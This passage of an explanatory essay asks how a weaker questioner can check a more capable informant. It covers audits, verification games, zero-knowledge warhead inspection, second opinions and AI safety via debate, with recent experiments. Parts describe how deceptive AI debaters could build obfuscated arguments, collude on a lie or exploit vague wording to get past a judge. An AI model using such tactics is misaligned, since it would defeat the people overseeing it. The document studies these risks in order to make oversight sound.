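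People trust these conjectures mainly because experts have tried and failed to refute them. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December 2026) shows how this trust can be misplaced. While testing unreleased models, the two AI companies each discovered that some of the codes securing internet traffic are weaker than their users believed. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They have withheld their methods.

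Users of the affected systems had therefore been relying on a false assumption, and they had no warning from the record of failed attempts. That record would have looked the same if someone had already succeeded and kept quiet. A questioner should be especially wary of such an assumption when the informant is cleverer than she is, because it concerns what the informant can't do, which she is badly placed to judge.

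Looking for weaknesses can also strengthen trust in the systems that survive. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, before it could affect any systems in use. One hopeful comment on such work, quoted by Willison (2026), is that in the best case people will gain real confidence in the hard problems they have identified, unless AI undermines all of them. But surviving attacks by today's models is weaker evidence that a system would withstand a much better one.

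### Proofs that a machine checks

An informant can also write out a complete proof and let the questioner's computer check every step. In the proof-checking language Lean, a small program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter who wrote the proof or why. A false theorem can't pass unless the program has a bug or the proof relies on a false assumption.

The questioner still has to read the theorem, because it may not mean what she thinks. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A statement that relies on this may be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. A dishonest informant could also prove something about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so he could prove anything about them, and Lean would rightly accept the proof.

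The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that formal proofs are highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. He says the attack on HAWK was easier to verify, because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the system and see whether it recovered the keys.

A result in one of four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published in November 2026 shows why the wording matters. Lattice cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found the results and that the proofs were in Lean. The main theorem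 gives a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems.

People who could never have found the method could therefore be confident that the theorem was true. But the Lean check couldn't show whether the method threatened the codes they planned to use, because that depended on which lattice problems the theorem covered. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers compared the theorem with the US standards and concluded that it didn't break them.

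If even a computer's check would take too long, the questioner can sample the proof. Aaronson describes a way to rewrite any formal proof so that any error is spread throughout the text. The questioner still has to know what the theorem says, but she can become confident that the proof is valid by reading only 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits (ones and zeros). In an ordinary proof of 10,000 steps with one false step, looking at 20 random steps would find the error only 0.2% of the time.

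### Making lies unprofitable

Most of the patient's questions don't have a formal proof or a random test. But someone who can punish lies may be able to deter them by checking a random sample of answers.

Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, an informant gains G from an undetected lie and loses L from a detected one. If the probability of detection is q, a lie gains him (1 − q) × G − q × L on average. He therefore benefits from lying only when q is below G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 10%. At a detection rate of 5%, he gains 5 on average from each lie, and at 12% he loses 2. A rate above the threshold deters him even if he knows it, as long as he doesn't know which answers the questioner will check.

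The probability of detecting a lie is usually lower than the share of answers the questioner checks. If a check exposes only half of all lies, she has to check more than 20% of answers to raise that probability above 10%. If a second doctor would notice only one in 20 of a skilled doctor's lies, even checking every answer wouldn't deter him. So a more capable informant can defeat an audit, though he couldn't defeat the ball test.

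The threshold also rises with what the informant stands to gain. If one lie is worth 1,000 and the penalty is still 90, the questioner has to detect it more than 92% of the time. An informant like Sobel's enemy, who saves his lie for a question that matters, could ignore an audit designed for minor questions. The questioner should check important answers more often or set a larger penalty for lying about them.

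Larger penalties help here. If L were 990, a detection rate just above 1% would be enough. In the game that Ioannidis and colleagues analysed, harsher punishment didn't give the judge more useful information, because she checked only when she expected it to be worthwhile, so she checked less when the punishment was harsher. An audit avoids this problem only if the questioner commits to a rate and keeps checking after the lies have stopped. A patient usually can't impose a penalty, but a medical regulator or an insurer can.

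### When the questioner can check only one fact

A questioner who can't punish lies may still learn something by letting the informant choose what she checks. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can verify only one of the facts that matter to her. In one example, an employer has time to interview only one of a job applicant's two former employers. The applicant wants the job whatever his record, and he loses nothing by lying.

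Suppose his performance in each job was a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him if the two add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says and asks a former employer about the first job, her best rule is to hire him if the answer is at least ½. She then makes the wrong decision one time in four. She does better by asking him to name a job in which he scored at least ⅔, and hiring him if the former employer confirms it. She is then wrong one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no other rule leads to fewer errors.

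The rule works because the applicant knows it. If he did well in only one job, he directs her to that one, which she couldn't have picked out herself. She uses his knowledge without having to believe anything he says.

The remaining errors arise because one check can reveal only so much. Suppose an employer wants only workers who did well in both of their previous jobs, but can check just one job. A worker who did well in only one can say whatever the best applicants say, and will pass if the employer checks that job. Glazer and Rubinstein found that, for any rule the employer uses, the probabilities of error for three kinds of worker add up to at least 1: those who did well in both jobs, only the first, or only the second. If these are the only applicants and are equally common, the employer is wrong at least a third of the time.

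Sometimes it helps to choose at random which fact to check. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can check only one witness's testimony. She asks the lawyer what each witness says, then picks one to check. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, and a random check catches him half the time. If each witness tells one of ten equally likely stories, they agree 10% of the time, and the judge is wrong in 5% of cases. If she didn't choose at random, she would be wrong at least 9% of the time, because the lawyer could work out which testimony she would check.

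In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) describe a questioner who writes a questionnaire and decides which sets of answers to accept, using a rule the respondent can't fully understand. If the questionnaire is complicated enough, she can treat honest respondents exactly as she wants, while a dishonest one has almost no chance of finding false answers she will accept. Honest respondents don't need to understand the rule, because they only have to report the truth.

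Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 sets of answers. If the questioner accepts only 1,000 of them, someone who answers at random passes about once in 1,000 attempts, but an informant who could work out the acceptance rule would pass every time. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2018) describes cheats in this sort of model as using a procedure "anchored in the truth", which searches less widely than a determined liar might. This kind of check may work well on people filling in a form, but it is a poor choice against an informant who reasons better than the questioner.

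### Proving that a warhead is real

Some informants refuse to answer because the evidence would reveal a secret. Under a disarmament treaty, for example, a country might have to prove that the objects it was dismantling were real nuclear warheads. It could cheat by presenting fakes and keeping the real ones. But it wouldn't want foreign inspectors to measure a warhead freely, because they might learn its design.

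Earlier proposals put an "information barrier" between the measurement and the inspector, such as a device that measures the warhead but shows only a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers greatly complicate inspections and are difficult to certify. The inspector would have to trust that the device was displaying the true result, and the country would have to trust that it wasn't recording anything else.

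They proposed a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces the questioner of a claim without teaching her anything else. The ball test has this property, because the informant tells her only whether she switched the balls, and she knew that already. She can't use the test to convince anyone else, since she and the informant could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

For warheads, the inspector compares a test item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. In the procedure Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe, the country secretly preloads sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference item's image. The inspector then randomly chooses which set to use on each item, and a beam of neutrons passes through each item into its detectors.

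Suppose the counts should add up to 5,000 everywhere. At a point where a genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through, the country preloads 3,800. If the item is genuine, the inspector sees 5,000 at every point, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the design. If it is a fake that lets 2,000 neutrons through at that point, she sees 5,800 there.

The country could try to hide the fake by preloading one set with 3,000 at that point. But if the inspector used that set on the reference item, she would see 4,200. The country can't know which set she will choose, so it avoids detection only half the time. It would go undetected through five rounds about 3% of the time, and Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

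The test shows only that the two items match. If the reference item is a fake, every other fake of the same design will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference item themselves, at random, from missiles in service. They would also have to make sure nobody altered the detectors after they made their choice.

The method has had some testing. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reports calculations in which the method could detect the removal of material from a warhead while revealing nothing about its design. In September 2014, Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise to explore the method's merits for arms control. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them. If inspectors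 can use the method on real warheads, a country that refuses such an inspection will find it harder to claim that it is only protecting its designs.

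## Questioning several informants

A patient who can't test her doctor's claim that she needs an operation can ask a second doctor. If he agrees, she will probably feel surer that she needs it, but how much surer she should be depends on why he agreed.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the patient starts at even odds that she needs the operation, and each doctor gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether that is "yes" or "no". A "yes" from the first doctor is four times as likely if she needs the operation as if she doesn't, so it raises her odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The table shows what a second "yes" adds.

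| How the second doctor reached his answer | Her odds are multiplied by | Probability after both say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Examined her himself, without relying on the first | 4 | 94% |
| Copied the first, but caught half of any mistakes | 2 | 89% |
| Tossed a coin to decide whether to copy or examine her | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copied the first | 1 | 80% |

Goldman's general rule is that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted follower fails this test because he believes whatever the guru believes. A follower who accepts the guru's opinions 40% of the time also fails if he is no more likely to accept the true ones than the false ones. Goldman calls such people "non-discriminating reflectors".

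The doctors in the first row are conditionally independent. Once you know whether the patient needs the operation, one doctor's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. Such doctors can still agree often. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree in 68% of cases, mostly because they are both right. They would not be independent if they tended to make the same mistakes.

Informants can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who tell male chicks from female ones by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say that a chick is male, the probability that it is male is 90%, the same as if one person had said so. They may never have met, but anyone who knew one person's answer could have predicted all the others. Two doctors who learned the same rule for reading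 scans would likewise be wrong about the same patients.

A very reliable opinion can also add nothing if the questioner has already heard what it is based on. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends and adopts the majority's answer. If the friends are independent and each is right 80% of the time, Dawn is right about 90% of the time, more often than any of them. But someone who has already heard from all three friends learns nothing from Dawn.

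The patient therefore can't settle a dispute by counting doctors. If a hundred doctors who all follow one colleague tell her to have the operation, and two independent doctors tell her not to, the advice of the two outweighs that of the hundred by 16 to 4. Goldman also rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Experts in the same field often learn from the same few people, and laypeople can know this.

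### Followers who choose whom to follow

The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman dismissed followers too quickly. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the dispute, describes Coady's example of sensible people who believe whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts. These people can't predict the weather, but they know his record and may be good at recognising a good meteorologist, so their trust gives a newcomer some reason to trust him too.

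Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that people are warming the planet, they would be well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on.

Suppose the patient's doctor is equally likely to be good or to be guessing. Good doctors are right 90% of the time and guessers half the time, so his advice has a 70% chance of being right. The patient's neighbour asks around about doctors, and accepts the advice of good ones 90% of the time and of guessers 30% of the time. If the neighbour accepts this doctor's advice, the probability that the doctor is good rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability that his advice is right rises from 70% to 80%.

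So Coady is right that a follower's agreement can count as evidence, which refutes the looser claim that followers never add anything. But the example satisfies Goldman's rule. Good doctors are right more often, so as far as the patient can tell, the neighbour would accept the advice about 69% of the time if it were right and 40% of the time if it were wrong.

On Barnett's account of such cases, the neighbour's good opinion of the doctor supports his advice, and her agreement adds evidence only because it reveals that opinion. If the patient already knew that the neighbour had looked into the doctor and approved of him, she would learn nothing more from hearing that the neighbour accepted his diagnosis. Nor would she learn anything from ten more people who trusted the doctor on the neighbour's word. A doctor who lies only about things patients can't check will win the neighbour's approval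 as easily as an honest one.

Coady extends his argument to rumours. He thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people mostly repeat stories they find plausible. Alexandra's objection is stronger than this argument. People with the same false beliefs find the same false stories plausible, as when the blood libel spread among antisemites in medieval Europe. Alexandra cites research that found workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but people at work often have a stake in the truth and know which colleagues are reliable.

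### Colluding without communicating

Two dishonest doctors can agree on a false answer without speaking to each other, because each can predict what their patient will believe. Suppose both want her to have surgery, and both know she has read the hospital's leaflet about narrowing of the spine. If ten false diagnoses would fit her pain and each doctor chose one at random, they would pick the same one only 10% of the time. But each can work out that she is most likely to believe a diagnosis of narrowing, so both will probably give it.

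When two doctors would both profit from surgery, their agreement can count against their honesty. Suppose a patient thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that both are honest rather than both after her money. Honest doctors who are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, would agree in 68% of cases and both recommend surgery in 34%, while dishonest ones would always recommend it. If both doctors recommend surgery, the odds that they are honest fall to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%. She would learn more from a doctor who earns nothing from operations, especially if she doesn't tell him what the first doctor said or what she has read.

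### Greedy doctors

The greedy doctor problem is a thought experiment about whether a patient can get an honest diagnosis by choosing how to pay a doctor who cares only about his fee. If she pays him for each illness he finds, he will report one at every visit. If she pays him for finding her healthy, he will always say she is. A flat fee gives him no reason to examine her at all. *Ensembling the greedy doctor problem* notes that adding a second doctor doesn't help if he has the same motive to find illness.

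She could give the doctors opposite motives by paying Dr A only when both say she is healthy, and Dr B only when both say she is ill. The table shows how often each would earn his fee if she were ill at half her visits.

| How the doctors answer | Dr A earns his fee | Dr B earns his fee |
|---|---|---|
| A always says "healthy" and B always says "ill" | Never | Never |
| Each tosses his own coin | 25% of visits | 25% of visits |
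| Both report what they find | 50% | 50% |
| Both report the opposite of what they find | 50% | 50% |
| Both say "healthy" at one visit and "ill" at the next | 50% | 50% |

The doctors earn the most when they agree, and they can agree without talking by both telling the truth. But they earn just as much in the last two rows. In simulations of this scheme with simple learning programs as the doctors, each program settled on a single answer and kept giving it. When the programmer made them cooperate, half of the pairs reported the opposite of the truth. This happened without any aim to mislead, because true and reversed reports earned the same fees.

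If the patient knew the right diagnosis for even one visit, she could spot a pair of doctors who always reversed the truth, and from then on believe the opposite of what they said. This gets harder with more possible diagnoses. With ten, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the doctors' words to the illnesses, and only one is truthful.

Another scheme pits a detective against a single doctor. The detective sees the doctor's past diagnoses and tries to predict the next one. He gets the fee if he is right, and otherwise the doctor does. A doctor who always says "ill", or who alternates, soon earns nothing. The simulated doctors learned to base their answers on the patient's condition, because it was the only unpredictable information they had, but half of them again reported the reverse. A real doctor could earn just as much by tossing a coin instead of examining patients.

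*Ensembling the greedy doctor problem* proposes sending a large group of patients to both doctors. The doctors are paid only if they agree on every patient's diagnosis, and they earn nothing if they call everyone ill or everyone healthy. With twenty patients, that leaves 1,048,574 possible sets of answers, so each doctor has to pick one that they can expect the other to pick too. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point, and the proposal relies on the truth being the most obvious one.

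Readers soon suggested other patterns the doctors could follow, such as calling only the first patient ill, or calling everyone ill except the most obviously healthy patient. The proposal's author replied that the organiser could refuse to pay for patterns she had foreseen, but conceded that the scheme probably fails if doctors can rank patients from most to least ill. Another reader pointed out that doctors would follow the standard diagnostic guide even when they believed it was wrong. These schemes reward doctors for predicting each other's answers, so they produce the truth only when it is the easiest answer to predict.

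### Separate rooms

Questioning informants separately works better when each has to answer a random question without knowing what the other was asked. Suppose two informants claim they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The map has four countries, each bordering the other three, so the claim is false.

If the questioner asked one informant for the colours of two neighbouring countries, he could always give two different answers without committing to a colouring of the whole map. So she puts two informants in separate rooms and asks each for the colour of one country. Half the time she asks both about the same country, and their answers should match. Otherwise she asks them about two neighbouring countries, one each, and their answers should differ.

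The informants have to agree on a coloured map beforehand to be sure their answers match when the questioner asks them about the same country. With only three colours, at least one of the map's six borders must separate two countries of the same colour. The questioner picks such a border at least one time in 12, and no other plan gives the informants a better chance. They would pass 60 rounds only about 0.5% of the time.

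The guarantee holds even if the informants have spent years planning, know exactly how the questioner chooses her questions, and are identical copies who can predict each other perfectly, as long as neither can find out what she has just asked the other. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two separated informants can convince a questioner of the answer to any problem in a class called NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for her to read, and computer scientists believe it goes well beyond what a single informant can prove.

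In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use a similar method to stop an AI system from exploiting vague language. Suppose a system says that a nerve is "under pressure" and, when challenged later, says it meant the slight pressure found in most people. A questioner who saved a copy of the system when it made the statement can ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know where the argument went next, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. The system therefore has to settle on a meaning in advance or risk contradicting its own copy.

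### Setting informants against each other

A questioner can also choose informants who want to prove each other wrong. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so they can't both gain from a secret plan, as the greedy doctors could.

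Debate could help a judge who knows less than either debater. Suppose one debater gives a false total for 1,024 payments. When his opponent challenges it, he has to give separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512. At least one must be false, or they won't add up to the total he gave. The opponent picks a false one and challenges that. After ten rounds they are arguing about one payment, and the judge checks the debater's figure against the receipt. If the original total had been true, the debater could have given true figures throughout, and the receipt would have matched his figure.

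In theory, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that a single informant can prove through random mathematical challenges. But those challenges require the claim to be written as a formula, while a debate can use ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems arguing over a long piece of computer code. They might narrow the dispute to which version of a software library the code uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

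### Flaws that neither side can find

The judge in the payments example relies on the opponent to find the false subtotal, but an honest opponent may not be able to. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that when they had people debate physics questions, dishonest debaters could often produce a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. In a slightly tidied version, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. He picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. His opponent can run a quick test to prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so one of the two steps must be false. To say which, the opponent would need to know whether the smaller prime factor is above or below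 X. Anyone who could answer that for every X could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He assumes the claim is true and repeats the process. If his answer is wrong, he will almost certainly end up with some false assumptions, and he doesn't have to know which they are.

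Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks a few at random will probably miss the false one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an equally long sound argument. The judge can't ignore that objection, because if each step had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would hold only 37% of the time.

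Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes. This is a serious restriction because experts often know things they can't prove step by step to a layperson. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis and still lose the argument to a colleague who demands a reason for every step.

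In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues moved the burden of finding the mistake to the prover. This debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other debater, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that smaller claim. A prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself, because the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities and the prover can't reliably tell which of those probabilities are wrong.

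Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The argument with 1,000 steps isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. The same change would hardly affect an argument whose conclusion holds as long as 900 of its 1,000 pieces of evidence are sound.

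An honest prover will lose if all his arguments are unstable, even though his claim is true. The judge rejects some true answers in order to avoid believing false ones. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers first tested debate mainly with reading comprehension. The judge had to choose the right answer to a question about a story that only the advisers could read. In 2023 Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also compared the two in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in all three experiments were less accurate with one adviser than with two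 opposed ones. Many of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

These comparisons overstate debate's advantage for two reasons. First, a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, because the experimenters made the consultant lie that often. If the consultant could choose his answer and was right 90% of the time, the judge would be too. Second, in the hidden-story experiments, an opponent could help just by quoting a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the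 judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Debates have also helped people judge claims on which they already held opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate. Judges with mainstream views and judges with sceptical views improved by about the same amount.

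In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

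The debate mostly undid the judges' false beliefs, since their 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People did best when several voted and more confident votes counted for more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

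In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic, which was another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The scores below combine how well the judge recognised correct and incorrect solutions.

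| Model giving the answer | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

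In the three pairings where debate helped, the main change was that judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as one more opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Goldman's explanation, since a critic that can't assess solutions any better than the judge has little to add.

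A very weak judge may do better if the advisers settle their differences first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but made two stronger groups of judges 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This method is also riskier if the advisers want to deceive the judge, because they can agree on a lie, leaving nobody to object.

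Elasky and colleagues found that one independent criticism gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. A patient could therefore ask a second doctor what is wrong with the first one's reading of her scan, instead of only asking whether he agrees. If he says the narrowing the first doctor pointed to was already on a scan from ten years ago, before her pain began, she can ask the hospital for the old scan and have someone compare the two.
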